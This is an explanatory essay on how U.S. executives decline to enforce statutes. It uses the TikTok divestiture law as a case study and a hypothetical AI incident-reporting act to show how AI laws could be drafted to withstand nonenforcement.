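# When governments do not enforce the technology laws they pass, and how AI laws could be written to withstand it

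## How a law can be passed and still not be enforced

Nonenforcement is a decision by the executive not to apply a law's penalties or carry out the duties it creates, either in one case or in all cases. In the United States, the executive means the president and federal agencies or, in a state, the governor, attorney general and state agencies. Most nonenforcement is routine, because no agency has the staff to pursue every violation. But presidents have also declined to enforce whole statutes or large parts of them, most conspicuously the 2024 law that required TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, to find a new owner or leave the American market. Legislatures are now regulating companies that develop artificial intelligence, and they mostly rely on the same kinds of officials to enforce those laws.

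For example, an imaginary federal law, the AI Incident Act, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test their models for dangers and what they will do if they find any. It also requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Commerce Department must write a rule defining "serious incident", and the attorney general may sue violators for civil penalties. The act also has a waiver clause, which lets the president excuse or postpone compliance after certifying to Congress in writing that the national interest requires the waiver.

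### From enactment to penalty

A bill normally becomes law when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. Unless the text names another date, the law takes effect at once. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) describes these conventions and advises members to settle early who will carry out a policy and what happens if people do not follow it. The Incident Act takes effect a year after enactment, to give Commerce time to write its rule.

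Congress often leaves such details to an agency, whose regulations bind companies as a statute would. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires the agency to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before it issues a final one. The same procedure applies when the agency amends or repeals a rule, and the White House budget office reviews significant rules before they become final, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). Until Commerce finishes this process, a developer can argue that no event counts as a serious incident.

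A law can also go unenforced for lack of money. Congress authorizes spending in one law and usually appropriates it in another, so a statute can create an office without funding it. The Incident Act's office needs money to hire people who can understand technical reports and people who can do the harder work of finding incidents that companies did not report.

Finally, someone has to impose the penalty, often someone in a different department. Under the food and drug law that the Supreme Court considered in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the health secretary could recommend a criminal prosecution, but only the attorney general could bring one. Similarly, Commerce could document a flagrant breach of the Incident Act and the Justice Department could still never bring a case.

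Congress writes the law and decides how much money goes to enforcing it. Nearly everything else is up to people who answer to the president. The president nominates the heads of agencies, subject to the Senate's consent, and can dismiss most of them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended this power of dismissal to members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be partly independent. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects that the president can now also dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

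People outside the federal executive can enforce a law only if the law allows them to. A private right of action lets private persons sue those who break a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* warns drafters that courts rarely infer this right when Congress did not write it, and the Incident Act does not include one. Someone might instead sue the government to make it act, but they would need standing in federal court, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued to get more immigration arrests. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, even though the shortage of arrests cost them money, because federal courts have not traditionally heard demands that the government arrest or prosecute somebody else. States can also pass and enforce their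 own laws, unless Congress preempts them, meaning that federal law displaces state law. If the Incident Act preempted state reporting laws and the president then declined to enforce it, developers would have no enforced duty to report under either federal or state law.

### The duty to execute the law and the freedom to choose cases

The Take Care Clause of the Constitution obliges the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". *The Take Care Clause and Executive Discretion in the Enforcement of Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) explains that courts have read the clause both as imposing a duty on the president and as giving the president a power. The duty was at issue in *Kendall v. United States*, a nineteenth-century case. Congress had ordered the postmaster general to pay certain mail contractors a fixed sum, and he refused to pay it in full, apparently on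 the president's instructions. The Supreme Court held that he had to pay, and it rejected the idea that a duty to see laws executed implies a power to forbid their execution. But courts have also concluded that, because the president is responsible for enforcement, the president rather than a judge decides how to enforce the law.

That second reading supports enforcement discretion, the accepted freedom of officials to choose which violations to pursue. In *Enforcement Discretion*, the legal scholar Zachary Price (2014) describes it as the authority "to turn a blind eye to legal violations" and considers it central to both criminal justice and the administrative state. The two readings conflict once officials go from choosing which cases to pursue to choosing which laws to enforce.

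### Six routes to nonenforcement

The Incident Act could fail in at least six ways, and some of them leave much less of a public trace than others.

| Route | What happens to the Incident Act | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| One case dropped | A developer reports an incident 40 days late. Government lawyers judge the breach minor and do not sue. | Usually nothing, unless the company or an insider discloses it. |
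| Announced refusal | The president orders the attorney general not to sue anyone under the act. | An order or letters to companies. Later, perhaps, frameworks that nobody updates. |
| Waiver | The president certifies that the national interest requires a delay for the largest developers. | A certificate sent to Congress, and another when the first runs out. |
| Missing or narrow rule | Commerce never defines "serious incident", or limits it to events that kill at least 100 people. | A missed deadline, or a published rule that covers almost nothing. |
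| Empty office | Congress appropriates no money, or the executive withholds it or leaves posts vacant. | Reports go in and no findings come out. |
| Postponement by the legislature | Congress moves the start date back two years or cuts the penalty to zero. | A new statute. |

Dropping a single case is plainly lawful in all but unusual circumstances, such as a bribe. In *Heckler*, the leading authority, prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use the agency had never approved. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. An agency has to weigh its resources, priorities and chances of winning, which it can do better than a court, and it generally doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act.

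Congress can rebut that presumption by giving officials guidelines to follow, if it words them as commands to the officials. The drug law provided that violators "shall be imprisoned ... or fined", and the Court found that this did not require officials to prosecute. The Court contrasted the drug law with a law on union elections that commanded the labor secretary, who "shall" investigate a complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. An Incident Act under which a late developer "shall pay" a penalty therefore leaves the attorney general free to do nothing. If the act instead said that the attorney general "shall sue" whenever Commerce finds a breach, a court would at least have a standard to apply, though the Congressional Research Service cautions that tight limits on enforcement choices could themselves raise constitutional questions.

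The legality of an announced refusal to enforce a whole law is the most disputed matter on the list. *Heckler* expressly left open the case of an agency whose general policy is so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities, and *Texas* left open whether standing might be different if the executive "wholly abandoned" its duties to arrest or prosecute. The practice has grown. Congress has never repealed the federal ban on marijuana, but enforcement began to fade under President Obama, and 24 states had legalized recreational use by 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2025). Obama's administration also gave larger employers an extra year before taxing those that did not offer affordable health coverage, and gave some of them a further year. In 2025 the Trump administration paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, according to *Trump’s Continuing Illegal Refusal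 to Enforce the TikTok Ban*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power.

Few people on either side defend a power to cancel statutes, but they disagree about where discretion becomes cancellation. The Heritage Foundation's *Take Care Clause*, an essay from a conservative research institute, holds that a president can neither authorize private persons to break a law nor nullify it, yet enjoys "a great deal of enforcement discretion". Price, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, proposed presuming that officials may decline to enforce a law case by case, but may not, for policy reasons, exempt a whole category of conduct or promise nonenforcement in advance. Dorf on Law's *Wait, Can He Actually Do That?*, a blog post on the first TikTok order, found the 75-day pause on its own well within ordinary discretion. It objected to the accompanying promise that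 the government would not sue later over what companies did during the pause. Such a promise does not bind the government, and the default time limit for federal civil penalties is five years. A developer that stopped reporting incidents on a president's word would still be breaking the Incident Act, and a later attorney general, or the same one after a quarrel, could sue.

Waivers are lawful when the president meets the conditions Congress wrote, even if the waiver leaves the law without effect. Congress's 2026 sanctions on Russia are a recent example. In July the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) supported the bill and noted that it would "mandate" sanctions. FDD Action (2026), a foreign-policy advocacy group, praised the measures as hard to undo, because any waiver would require a written certification to Congress that it served the national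 interest. President Trump signed the act on September 18. On October 16, two days before sanctions on Russia were due to begin, he waived them, as Portland State University's *Public Law, Policy, and Public Administration* (2026) records. The Incident Act has the same kind of waiver clause, and a president could use it about as easily.

A waiver is legally doubtful when its conditions are not met. In June 2026 the administration planned to lift sanctions on Iranian oil although a statute barred it from doing so while Congress reviewed an agreement with Iran. Semafor reported that Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, thought the president probably lacked the authority but that a lawsuit would likely fail because few people would have standing. On several of these routes, the government may act unlawfully without anyone being able to stop it.

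The executive is in a weaker position when a law requires it to write rules. An agency that misses a statutory deadline has failed in a duty, and courts have been more willing to review a refusal to write rules than a refusal to prosecute, as the *Harvard Law Review* notes in its comment on *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*. But an agency can lawfully write a narrow rule if the statute's text allows that reading. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2025) says the first Trump administration used novel readings of statutes to limit agencies' own authority, and in 2025 the Treasury used a rule to exempt most companies from a law on disclosing who owns them. The Commerce Department could severely weaken the Incident Act by writing a narrow definition, but it would normally have to publish its reasons, which opponents could then challenge in court.

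Either Congress or the president can leave an office without money. Congress may lawfully decline to fund it. Presidents have much less room to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. President Nixon tried this from 1972 to end programs he opposed, and most of the courts that heard the disputes, including the Supreme Court, ruled against him. Vacancies are less clear-cut. Some commissions cannot act without a quorum, a minimum number of members, so a commission that loses too many members stops work even if nobody has refused to enforce the law. The Senate can cause this by not confirming nominees, and a president who has the power to dismiss commissioners can cause it by dismissing them and not naming replacements.

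Postponement by the legislature is clearly lawful, because the body that made the law is changing it. A legislature can also end a law's enforcement without repealing it. In 2017, Congress cut the penalty for going without health insurance to $0 but left the duty to have insurance in the law. When two people later challenged that duty, the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the duty no longer carried a penalty.

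### Hostile and indifferent executives

An executive may miss a law's deadline because it is hostile to the law and uses its powers against it, or because it is indifferent and gives its time and staff to other things.

The difference between indifference and hostility matters because they call for different remedies. Suppose the Incident Act contained an automatic default, a consequence that takes effect if officials miss a deadline. If Commerce issued no rule within a year, "serious incident" would mean any event in which a model causes a death or a major breach of computer security. This would largely solve the problem of an indifferent Commerce Department, because developers would have a definite duty and many would comply on their lawyers' advice without waiting for an inspector. But a hostile administration could replace the default with a narrower rule, sign waivers, or announce that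 it will not sue. To withstand that, the act would need enforcers whom the president does not direct, such as state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

It is not always possible to tell which kind of nonenforcement is occurring. Velikonja observes in *Accountability for Nonenforcement* that even large changes in enforcement can generally pass for reasoned shifts of policy. The Outside the Beltway blog post *Trump Not Enforcing the Law* quotes a press account of a deliberate slowdown under President Trump. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen federal employees across seven agencies. Someone reading only the agencies' public announcements might well have mistaken the slowdown for a backlog.

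A government's attitude toward enforcement can also change. Velikonja notes that almost every new administration in recent decades has promised to deregulate some area, Democrats for people living in poverty and Republicans for business. If a statute has a year's lead time and requires a rule to be written, the government that wanted it can easily be out of office before it is enforced. The Russia sanctions went unenforced even without a change of government.

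## The TikTok law: upheld by the Supreme Court, then not enforced

The TikTok law took effect on January 19, 2025, the day before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he renewed the order four times over the following year. The House had passed the law by 360 votes to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18, and every judge who considered it upheld it, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's essay *The TikTok ban that wasn’t* (2025).

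### What the law required

The U.S. Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024 as one division of *Public Law 118-50* (2024), a package that also contained military aid for Israel. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, operates in China and must obey Chinese law. American security officials worried that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' personal data or influence which videos they watched.

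The law prohibited app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies from running it on their servers. Using the app stayed legal. The law named ByteDance and TikTok, and the ban on their apps took effect 270 days after enactment without any official having to act.

ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that met two tests. First, the app could no longer be under the control of a foreign adversary (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea). A stake of 20% or more, held directly or indirectly by persons based in those countries, counted as control. Second, the sale had to rule out "any operational relationship" between TikTok's American operations and ByteDance, including agreements to share data and cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, the software that picks videos for each user. The president was to decide whether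 a sale met both tests, after consulting the relevant agencies.

The law let the president postpone the ban once, by at most 90 days. To do so, the president had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a qualified divestiture, that the parties had made significant progress, and that binding legal agreements to complete the sale were in place. A full extension would have ended on April 19, 2025.

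A company that broke the ban faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. Only the attorney general could seek the penalty, and Congress gave private persons and states no right to enforce the law. Congress wrote that the attorney general "shall" investigate potential violations and "shall pursue enforcement" after determining that one had occurred. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court distinguished this kind of command to an official from an ordinary penalty clause.

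### The ruling, the shutdown and the return of service

TikTok and a group of its users challenged the law as a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and held that the law served an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. That interest was stopping China from collecting sensitive data on TikTok's 170 million American users. The justices did not consider what a president had to do to enforce the law.

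Biden, who had signed the law, had three days left in office. He indicated that he would not enforce it and would leave enforcement to his successor (Rozenshtein, *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, 2025).

When the ban began at midnight on January 19, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, even though the sitting president had said he would not enforce the law and the incoming one opposed it. Oracle and Akamai stopped providing TikTok's hosting and network services. TikTok also closed itself to American users, although the law did not strictly require this. The possible penalty was so large that the companies complied without waiting for a lawsuit, and for about 12 hours the ban worked as Congress had intended.

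Trump, still a private citizen, then publicly urged the companies to restore service. He promised an executive order that would delay the ban and protect them from liability for what they had already done. Oracle and Akamai switched TikTok back on that evening. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores for several more weeks.

### Five orders in a year

Trump signed the promised order on January 20. The order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), directed the attorney general to take no action under the law for 75 days. It also ruled out later action over what companies did during the pause or had done on January 19 and 20. Trump instructed the attorney general to write to each provider that "there has been no violation of the statute" and to resist any attempt by states or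 private parties to enforce the law.

Trump justified the pause by calling the start date, one day before his inauguration, "unfortunate timing" that left him unable to assess the security risks or negotiate a solution. He also wanted to review the intelligence on TikTok and the safeguards it had already adopted. These are plausible reasons for a new administration to delay enforcement for a few weeks, but they became less persuasive with each renewal. Trump gave no reasons when he signed *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025) on September 16.

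| Date of the order | End of the pause | Days after the law took effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 | 76 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 | 151 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 | 241 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | 331 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 | 369 |

None of the five orders used the 90-day extension that the law allowed. Trump probably could not have truthfully certified that its conditions were met, because no sale was in progress in January 2025, and TikTok and ByteDance signed binding agreements with the investors only in December, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Rozenshtein thinks that even a false certification would probably have protected the companies better than the orders did. The companies could then have cited a power that Congress had given the president, whereas the orders offered only a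 promise not to sue.

### The attorney general's letters

The Justice Department's promises to the companies became public on July 3, 2025, when the department released its letters in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The letters, titled *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), went to ten companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Akamai, Fastly, T-Mobile, Digital Realty and LG Electronics.

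Acting Attorney General James McHenry sent the first of these letters on January 30. He told Apple, Google, Microsoft and Fastly that they had committed no violation, had incurred no liability and could continue providing services to TikTok. Apple and Google did not restore the app then. Apple wrote back on February 8 and Google on February 10. On February 11 Pam Bondi, by then attorney general, replied to both that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" the United States might have against them for the period of the first pause. Her promise also covered ByteDance's other apps. Apple and Google then put TikTok back in their stores.

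Some companies got much better terms than others. All ten received a letter saying they had committed no violation, but only six got a letter giving up the government's claims: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, T-Mobile and Digital Realty. The one to Digital Realty gave up claims against Amazon, presumably because someone copied the text and forgot to change the name. Bondi later extended the promise to June 19 for Apple and Google. For the other four, it covered only the first pause, which ended on April 5.

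In the released letters to Oracle and Akamai, the government does not give up any claims. The letters date from April 5, eleven weeks after the two companies restored service. Oracle and Akamai had taken the largest risk but, judging by these letters, had the weaker written protection.

Bondi offered two legal grounds. First, Trump had determined that abruptly shutting down TikTok would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and Bondi concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe" on those powers. She did not point to any words in the statute that allowed this reading. Second, she relied on the attorney general's overall control of the government's lawsuits and authority to settle them as the basis for giving up claims. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*, published the day the letters came out, called her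 position a claim to the dispensing power, which English kings once asserted to excuse chosen people from a law in advance.

Some "no violation" findings covered conduct that had not happened yet. On April 5, Bondi told Apple that, based on her "review of the facts and circumstances", it had committed no violation in a period running to June 19. She could not have reviewed Apple's conduct after April 5. Rozenshtein had already pointed out a related problem with the January order. If hosting TikTok did not break the law during a pause, it is hard to explain why it would break the law the day after.

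### How much the companies risked

For a company that served every American user, the maximum penalty was 170 million users times $5,000, or $850 billion. A court could impose far less, since Congress set no minimum. But the maximum applied to each company that broke the law, so Oracle and Akamai could face separate penalties.

Hosting companies initially risked larger penalties than app stores, because the law counted only users who reached TikTok as a result of a company's own violation. Almost anyone who opened the app relied on its hosts, so their count could approach 170 million within days. Most users already had TikTok on their phones, so an app store's count grew only as people downloaded or updated it. A store that supplied updates to 20 million people would face a maximum penalty of $100 billion. Over a year of updates, a store's count could include most of its TikTok users, so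 its lower exposure mattered mainly in the first weeks.

Oracle and Akamai nevertheless restored service within a day, relying only on the president-elect's word. Apple and Google, with less at stake, waited for two rounds of letters. Rozenshtein finds this ironic and says it is still unclear whether the companies' lawyers considered the risk acceptable or their executives overruled them. Restoring service had some obvious attractions: TikTok was a valuable customer, the only official who could sue had promised not to, and refusing would have meant defying an incoming president's public request.

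Google's lawyers called the risk of liability "hypothetical", but Akamai warned investors in its February 2025 annual report that, despite the attorney general's assurances, "there is no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability". Akamai's warning was more accurate, given how courts have treated such assurances.

### Whether the promises would hold up in court

A company sued by a later attorney general would probably plead entrapment by estoppel, a defense for people who broke a law because the government had told them their conduct was legal. Rozenshtein, drawing on Zachary Price's work, traces the defense to three Supreme Court decisions.

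In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), officials led witnesses to believe that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But a state immunity law had taken that privilege away, and Ohio convicted the witnesses for refusing. The Court overturned the convictions. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), it protected demonstrators whom the police had allowed to protest in a place where state law prohibited it. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), it ruled for a company that had relied on an agency's longstanding interpretation of an environmental statute.

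Lower courts have applied these decisions narrowly. They generally require that an official told the defendant the conduct was lawful and that the defendant reasonably believed it. A promise not to prosecute is usually not enough, even when the result is very unfair to someone who trusted it. Price attributes this to the courts' need to weigh fairness to the defendant against the separation of powers. If every such promise were binding, a president could suspend any statute by promising not to enforce it.

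Trump's order to the Justice Department not to sue therefore gives the companies little protection. The statement that they had committed no violation is more useful, because it resembles the assurances in *Raley* and *Cox*. In January, before any letters existed, Rozenshtein saw two weaknesses in relying on that statement. The executive order ended with a standard disclaimer that it created no enforceable rights. Large companies with excellent lawyers could also hardly claim to have been misled about a plain ban on hosting, especially after they had obeyed the ban on January 19.

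The letters partly answer his first objection, because they contain no such disclaimer and came from the one official with the power to enforce the law, addressed to each company by name. They do little to answer the second. Apple would have to persuade a judge that it reasonably believed the attorney general over the words of the statute, even though it had removed the app because of those words. Oracle and Akamai also can't have relied on the letters in the hours before Trump took office, because the letters had not been written yet.

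Bondi's surrender of claims may not bind a later attorney general. She relied on the power to settle cases, but her letters do not mention any pending lawsuit or anything the companies gave in return. A court could treat the letters as valid releases or as further promises not to enforce the law.

The companies will face this uncertainty for years. Under the default five-year limit for civil penalties, the government can sue over the earliest violations until January 2030 and over the latest until January 2031. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor will have one to two years to sue. Trump could also have changed his mind at any time. Rozenshtein argues that this gave the White House enormous leverage over the companies on unrelated matters, since each pause lasted at most four months and they needed the next one.

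### The joint venture

In the last of the five orders, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), Trump extended the pause and determined that a proposed sale would be a qualified divestiture once the parties signed the final agreements. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, one day before the pause ran out and 368 days after the ban took effect.

The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX own 15% each. Existing ByteDance shareholders hold 30.1% and ByteDance itself 19.9%, according to Caixin Global (2025), which leaves about 5% for other new investors. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder (Yicai, *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*). TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seven board seats.

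The joint venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, moderating content and securing the algorithm. It licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data, with Oracle checking compliance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes*. Separate American companies, wholly owned by ByteDance, still run TikTok's advertising, marketing and e-commerce. Axios reported that the deal valued the American business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year.

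#### The administration's view

Trump made his determination after a review led by the vice president that included the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence director's office. He found that the sale met both of the law's tests. Chinese owners would hold less than 20% of the joint venture, which would be based in the United States and would control the algorithm, the code and content decisions. An American company would store sensitive data. Outside security partners would monitor software updates and data flows, and all recommendation models that used American data would have to be retrained. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) added that the directors would have experience in national security and cybersecurity.

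The wording of the statute helps the administration. Congress defined a qualified divestiture as one that "the President determines" will end foreign control and rule out an operational relationship, and it did not give that judgment to a court or an independent agency. The administration could also fairly say that it had obtained a change of ownership, which years of earlier negotiations had not produced.

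#### The objections

On the published figures, the deal passes the ownership test by a tenth of a percentage point. The law adds together all stakes held directly or indirectly by persons based in China, so a small Chinese holding among the existing ByteDance shareholders would bring the total to the 20% limit. Trump found that the combined share would stay below 20%, but the order does not list the owners.

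The ban on an operational relationship is a more serious problem. In *A TikTok ‘Deal’?* (2025), written the day after Trump approved the plan, Kate Klonick and Rozenshtein argued that licensing the algorithm would probably be legal if ByteDance handed over a complete copy of the code once and the joint venture then maintained it alone, but almost certainly illegal if ByteDance kept supplying updates, fixing bugs or renewing the license. They asked why the order required such intense monitoring of software updates if no relationship with ByteDance remained. Rozenshtein disclosed that he consulted, on unrelated matters, for one of the parties reportedly involved in the deal.

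Even under the deal's final terms, ByteDance and the joint venture seem to need some kind of operational relationship. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, and its subsidiaries still sell the advertising for an app that the joint venture is supposed to operate separately. Senator Edward Markey concluded that a relationship continued, although he considered the law's goal of complete separation unworkable. About four months after the deal, he wrote in a letter to the joint venture, published by his office, that Trump had "effectively deemed" the law satisfied. Two investors in rival companies made a similar argument when they sued the administration in 2026, as CBS News reported in *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026).

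Fortune (2026) reports that the joint venture largely follows Project Texas, an earlier ByteDance proposal, and differs mainly in ownership. Under Project Texas, ByteDance offered to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. Oracle was a partner in that plan too. The proposal did not satisfy Congress, which went on to pass the TikTok law.

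Based on the published terms, then, the sale appears to have met the ownership test and probably failed the other one. A firm conclusion would require reading the license agreement, which Klonick and Rozenshtein expect to remain confidential. They think Apple, Google and the hosts now have a strong defense because the companies can rely on the president's determination even if it was wrong. That defense applies only to what the companies did after the sale. Under the statute, a late divestiture ends the ban from then on, but nothing in the text removes liability for earlier violations.

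### Why the law was easy not to enforce

Congress tried to reduce the law's dependence on the executive. It named the company, fixed the start date and set a penalty too large for businesses to ignore, and on January 19 this was enough to make TikTok's hosts cut off service. But only the attorney general, whom the president could dismiss, had the power to sue for the penalty. Once the president-elect promised that this power would not be used, the hosts restored service within hours. A lack of staff was not the problem, since in September 2025 the web page *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025) still listed the Justice Department's National Security Division as responsible for enforcement.

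The law required the attorney general to "pursue enforcement" only if an investigation led to "a determination that a violation has occurred", and the attorney general both conducted the investigation and made the determination. By writing that nobody had violated the law, Bondi avoided having to enforce it. Congress had set no deadline for an investigation, required no published explanation and given nobody else the power to find a violation.

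The conditions on the 90-day extension were strict, but Trump faced no penalty for ignoring them. To use the extension, he would have had to certify things to Congress that were not true. He could instead halt enforcement by executive order as often as he liked, without certifying anything.

The law also sets much stricter requirements for adding an app to the ban than for removing one. Before applying the law to another company's app, the president must issue a public notice and send Congress a public report describing the security concern, at least 30 days in advance. To find that a sale satisfies the law, the president only has to consult other agencies, and does not have to publish the terms, explain how they meet the two tests or tell Congress anything. Anyone who wants to challenge that finding must file in a single appeals court in Washington within 90 days, possibly without having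 seen the contract.

Finally, the start date was badly timed for enforcement. The law took effect 270 days after Biden signed it on April 24, 2024. That was Sunday, January 19, 2025, his last full day in office. His administration, which had defended the law in court, had about a day and a half to enforce it and had already decided to leave enforcement to Trump.

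## The case that presidents may decline to enforce a law

Biden and Trump both left the TikTok law unenforced, Biden for a day and a half and Trump for a year. Presidents of both parties had made similar decisions before, and their lawyers and some judges have developed several arguments that presidents may do this. Some of these arguments justify only choosing which cases to pursue, while others would allow a president to set aside an entire statute.

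### Limited resources and elected priorities

The most widely accepted argument is practical. Federal law prohibits far more conduct than the government could investigate, so officials have to choose which violations to pursue. During the Supreme Court hearing in *United States v. Texas*, a dispute over immigration arrests, Justice Brett Kavanaugh remarked that there are "almost never enough resources" to detain everyone who should be detained. He also pointed to a tradition of reading statutes "against the backdrop of prosecutorial discretion", as The Marshall Project (2022) reported. On this view, when Congress prohibits something, it knows that officials will pursue only some of the violators, and it accepts this unless it writes otherwise into the law.

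Somebody then has to set priorities, and the president has a good claim to do it because voters can remove a president but not a career prosecutor. In *Trump v. United States*, which Jack Goldsmith quotes in Executive Functions, the Supreme Court said the executive may decide "how to prioritize and how aggressively to pursue legal actions". In 2025, for example, the Trump administration gave lower priority to the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. A published policy can also be fairer than thousands of separate decisions, in which prosecutors in different cities might treat the same conduct differently without anyone outside knowing why.

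But voters also elect Congress. A president who dislikes a bill can veto it, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has no comparable vote to override a refusal to enforce. The argument from scarce resources also fails for laws that take few resources to enforce. The TikTok law applied to a small number of large companies that were openly providing the banned services, so the attorney general could have enforced it with a few lawsuits.

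### *Heckler v. Chaney*

The Supreme Court gave enforcement discretion its strongest support in *Heckler*, the lethal injection case. The Texas and Oklahoma prisoners argued that untrained staff would probably administer the drugs and might cause a painful death. They asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against this unapproved use by requiring warning labels, seizing the drugs and recommending prosecution of the suppliers.

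The agency's commissioner doubted that he had authority over executions. He said he would not act even if he had it, because the agency usually pursued unapproved uses only when they involved a serious danger to public health or "a blatant scheme to defraud".

The prisoners sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows lawsuits over an agency's failure to act but not over decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". The trial judge ruled for the agency, but a divided appeals court reversed. The majority relied on an FDA policy statement that the agency was "obligated" to investigate unapproved uses that became widespread or endangered the public. It also found it irrational for the agency to regulate drugs used to euthanize animals but not drugs used to execute people.

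The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the prisoners. Writing for eight of the nine justices, Justice William Rehnquist held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, although they normally presume they can review what an agency does. He gave three reasons. An agency knows its own resources better than a court does, and a refusal to act often leaves a judge with no specific exercise of power to examine. A refusal to enforce also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which has long belonged to the executive because the Take Care Clause assigns it the execution of the laws. Rehnquist acknowledged that agencies might enforce too weakly, but he thought Congress should decide whether courts ought to police them.

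The exception for abdication appears in a footnote about an agency that has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" that amounts to abdication. Rehnquist did not decide whether courts could review such a policy, but he noted that the agency's governing statute might show that Congress had not left that choice to the agency. Justice William Brennan joined the opinion on the understanding that it also left open several other situations, including an agency's refusal to enforce its own valid regulations.

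Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce like any other agency decision, while deferring to an agency that was honestly dividing limited resources. The FDA would still have won under his approach, since the problem affected only about 200 people and the states closely controlled the use of the drugs. But a court could have examined whether the agency's stated reason was the real one.

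Defenders of nonenforcement can fairly cite *Heckler* to show that judges should usually stay out of these decisions, but the case is weaker support for the claim that a refusal to enforce is lawful. Rehnquist wrote in the same opinion that Congress "did not set agencies free to disregard legislative direction", and a president still has a duty to execute the law even when no court can enforce that duty.

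### Prosecution as an executive power

As an appeals judge, Kavanaugh (2013) argued more broadly in *In re Aiken County* that Congress cannot require the executive to prosecute people who break a law. No other judge joined that part of his opinion. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution separated the power to make laws from the power to prosecute in order to protect liberty, so a president's discretion is an "independent protection for individual citizens against the enforcement of oppressive laws". If he is right, even a statute that ordered the attorney general to sue might not bind a president.

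Law & Liberty's *The President Does Not Have a Constitutional Power of Prosecutorial Discretion* quotes this passage to dispute it. Congress cannot take the discretion away if it comes from the Constitution, but can remove it by writing clearly enough if it comes from how courts read statutes, as Kavanaugh's later remark about reading them against a backdrop suggests. *Heckler* supports the second view, because Rehnquist wrote that Congress may limit an agency's enforcement power. The appeal to liberty is also weaker when a law restrains companies to protect other people, as the TikTok law did.

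Kavanaugh set limits on his own argument. In a case about a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume a review that it had stopped although a statute required it to continue. Presidents and agencies, he wrote, may not ignore statutory mandates "merely because of policy disagreement with Congress", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The D.C. Circuit Goes Nuclear*. Under his reasoning, the attorney general could decline to sue a developer under the Incident Act, but the Commerce Department could not refuse to write its rule.

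### Laws a president considers unconstitutional

Thomas Jefferson refused to enforce the Sedition Act of 1798, which punished criticism of the government. He reasoned that the act violated the Constitution, which he had sworn to defend, and that an unconstitutional act was not law (Root, 2025, *Trump Won't Enforce the TikTok Ban. Is That Constitutional?*).

*Unconstitutional Statutes* (1994) sets out a more cautious version of this argument for modern presidents. Walter Dellinger wrote the memo as President Clinton's head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions. He argued that a president should first presume that a statute is valid and, where possible, read it in a way that avoids the constitutional problem. If the problem remains, the president may decline to execute the statute only after concluding that it is unconstitutional and that the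 Supreme Court would probably agree. Even then, the president should weigh how a refusal would affect people's rights and whether it would help bring the question before a court.

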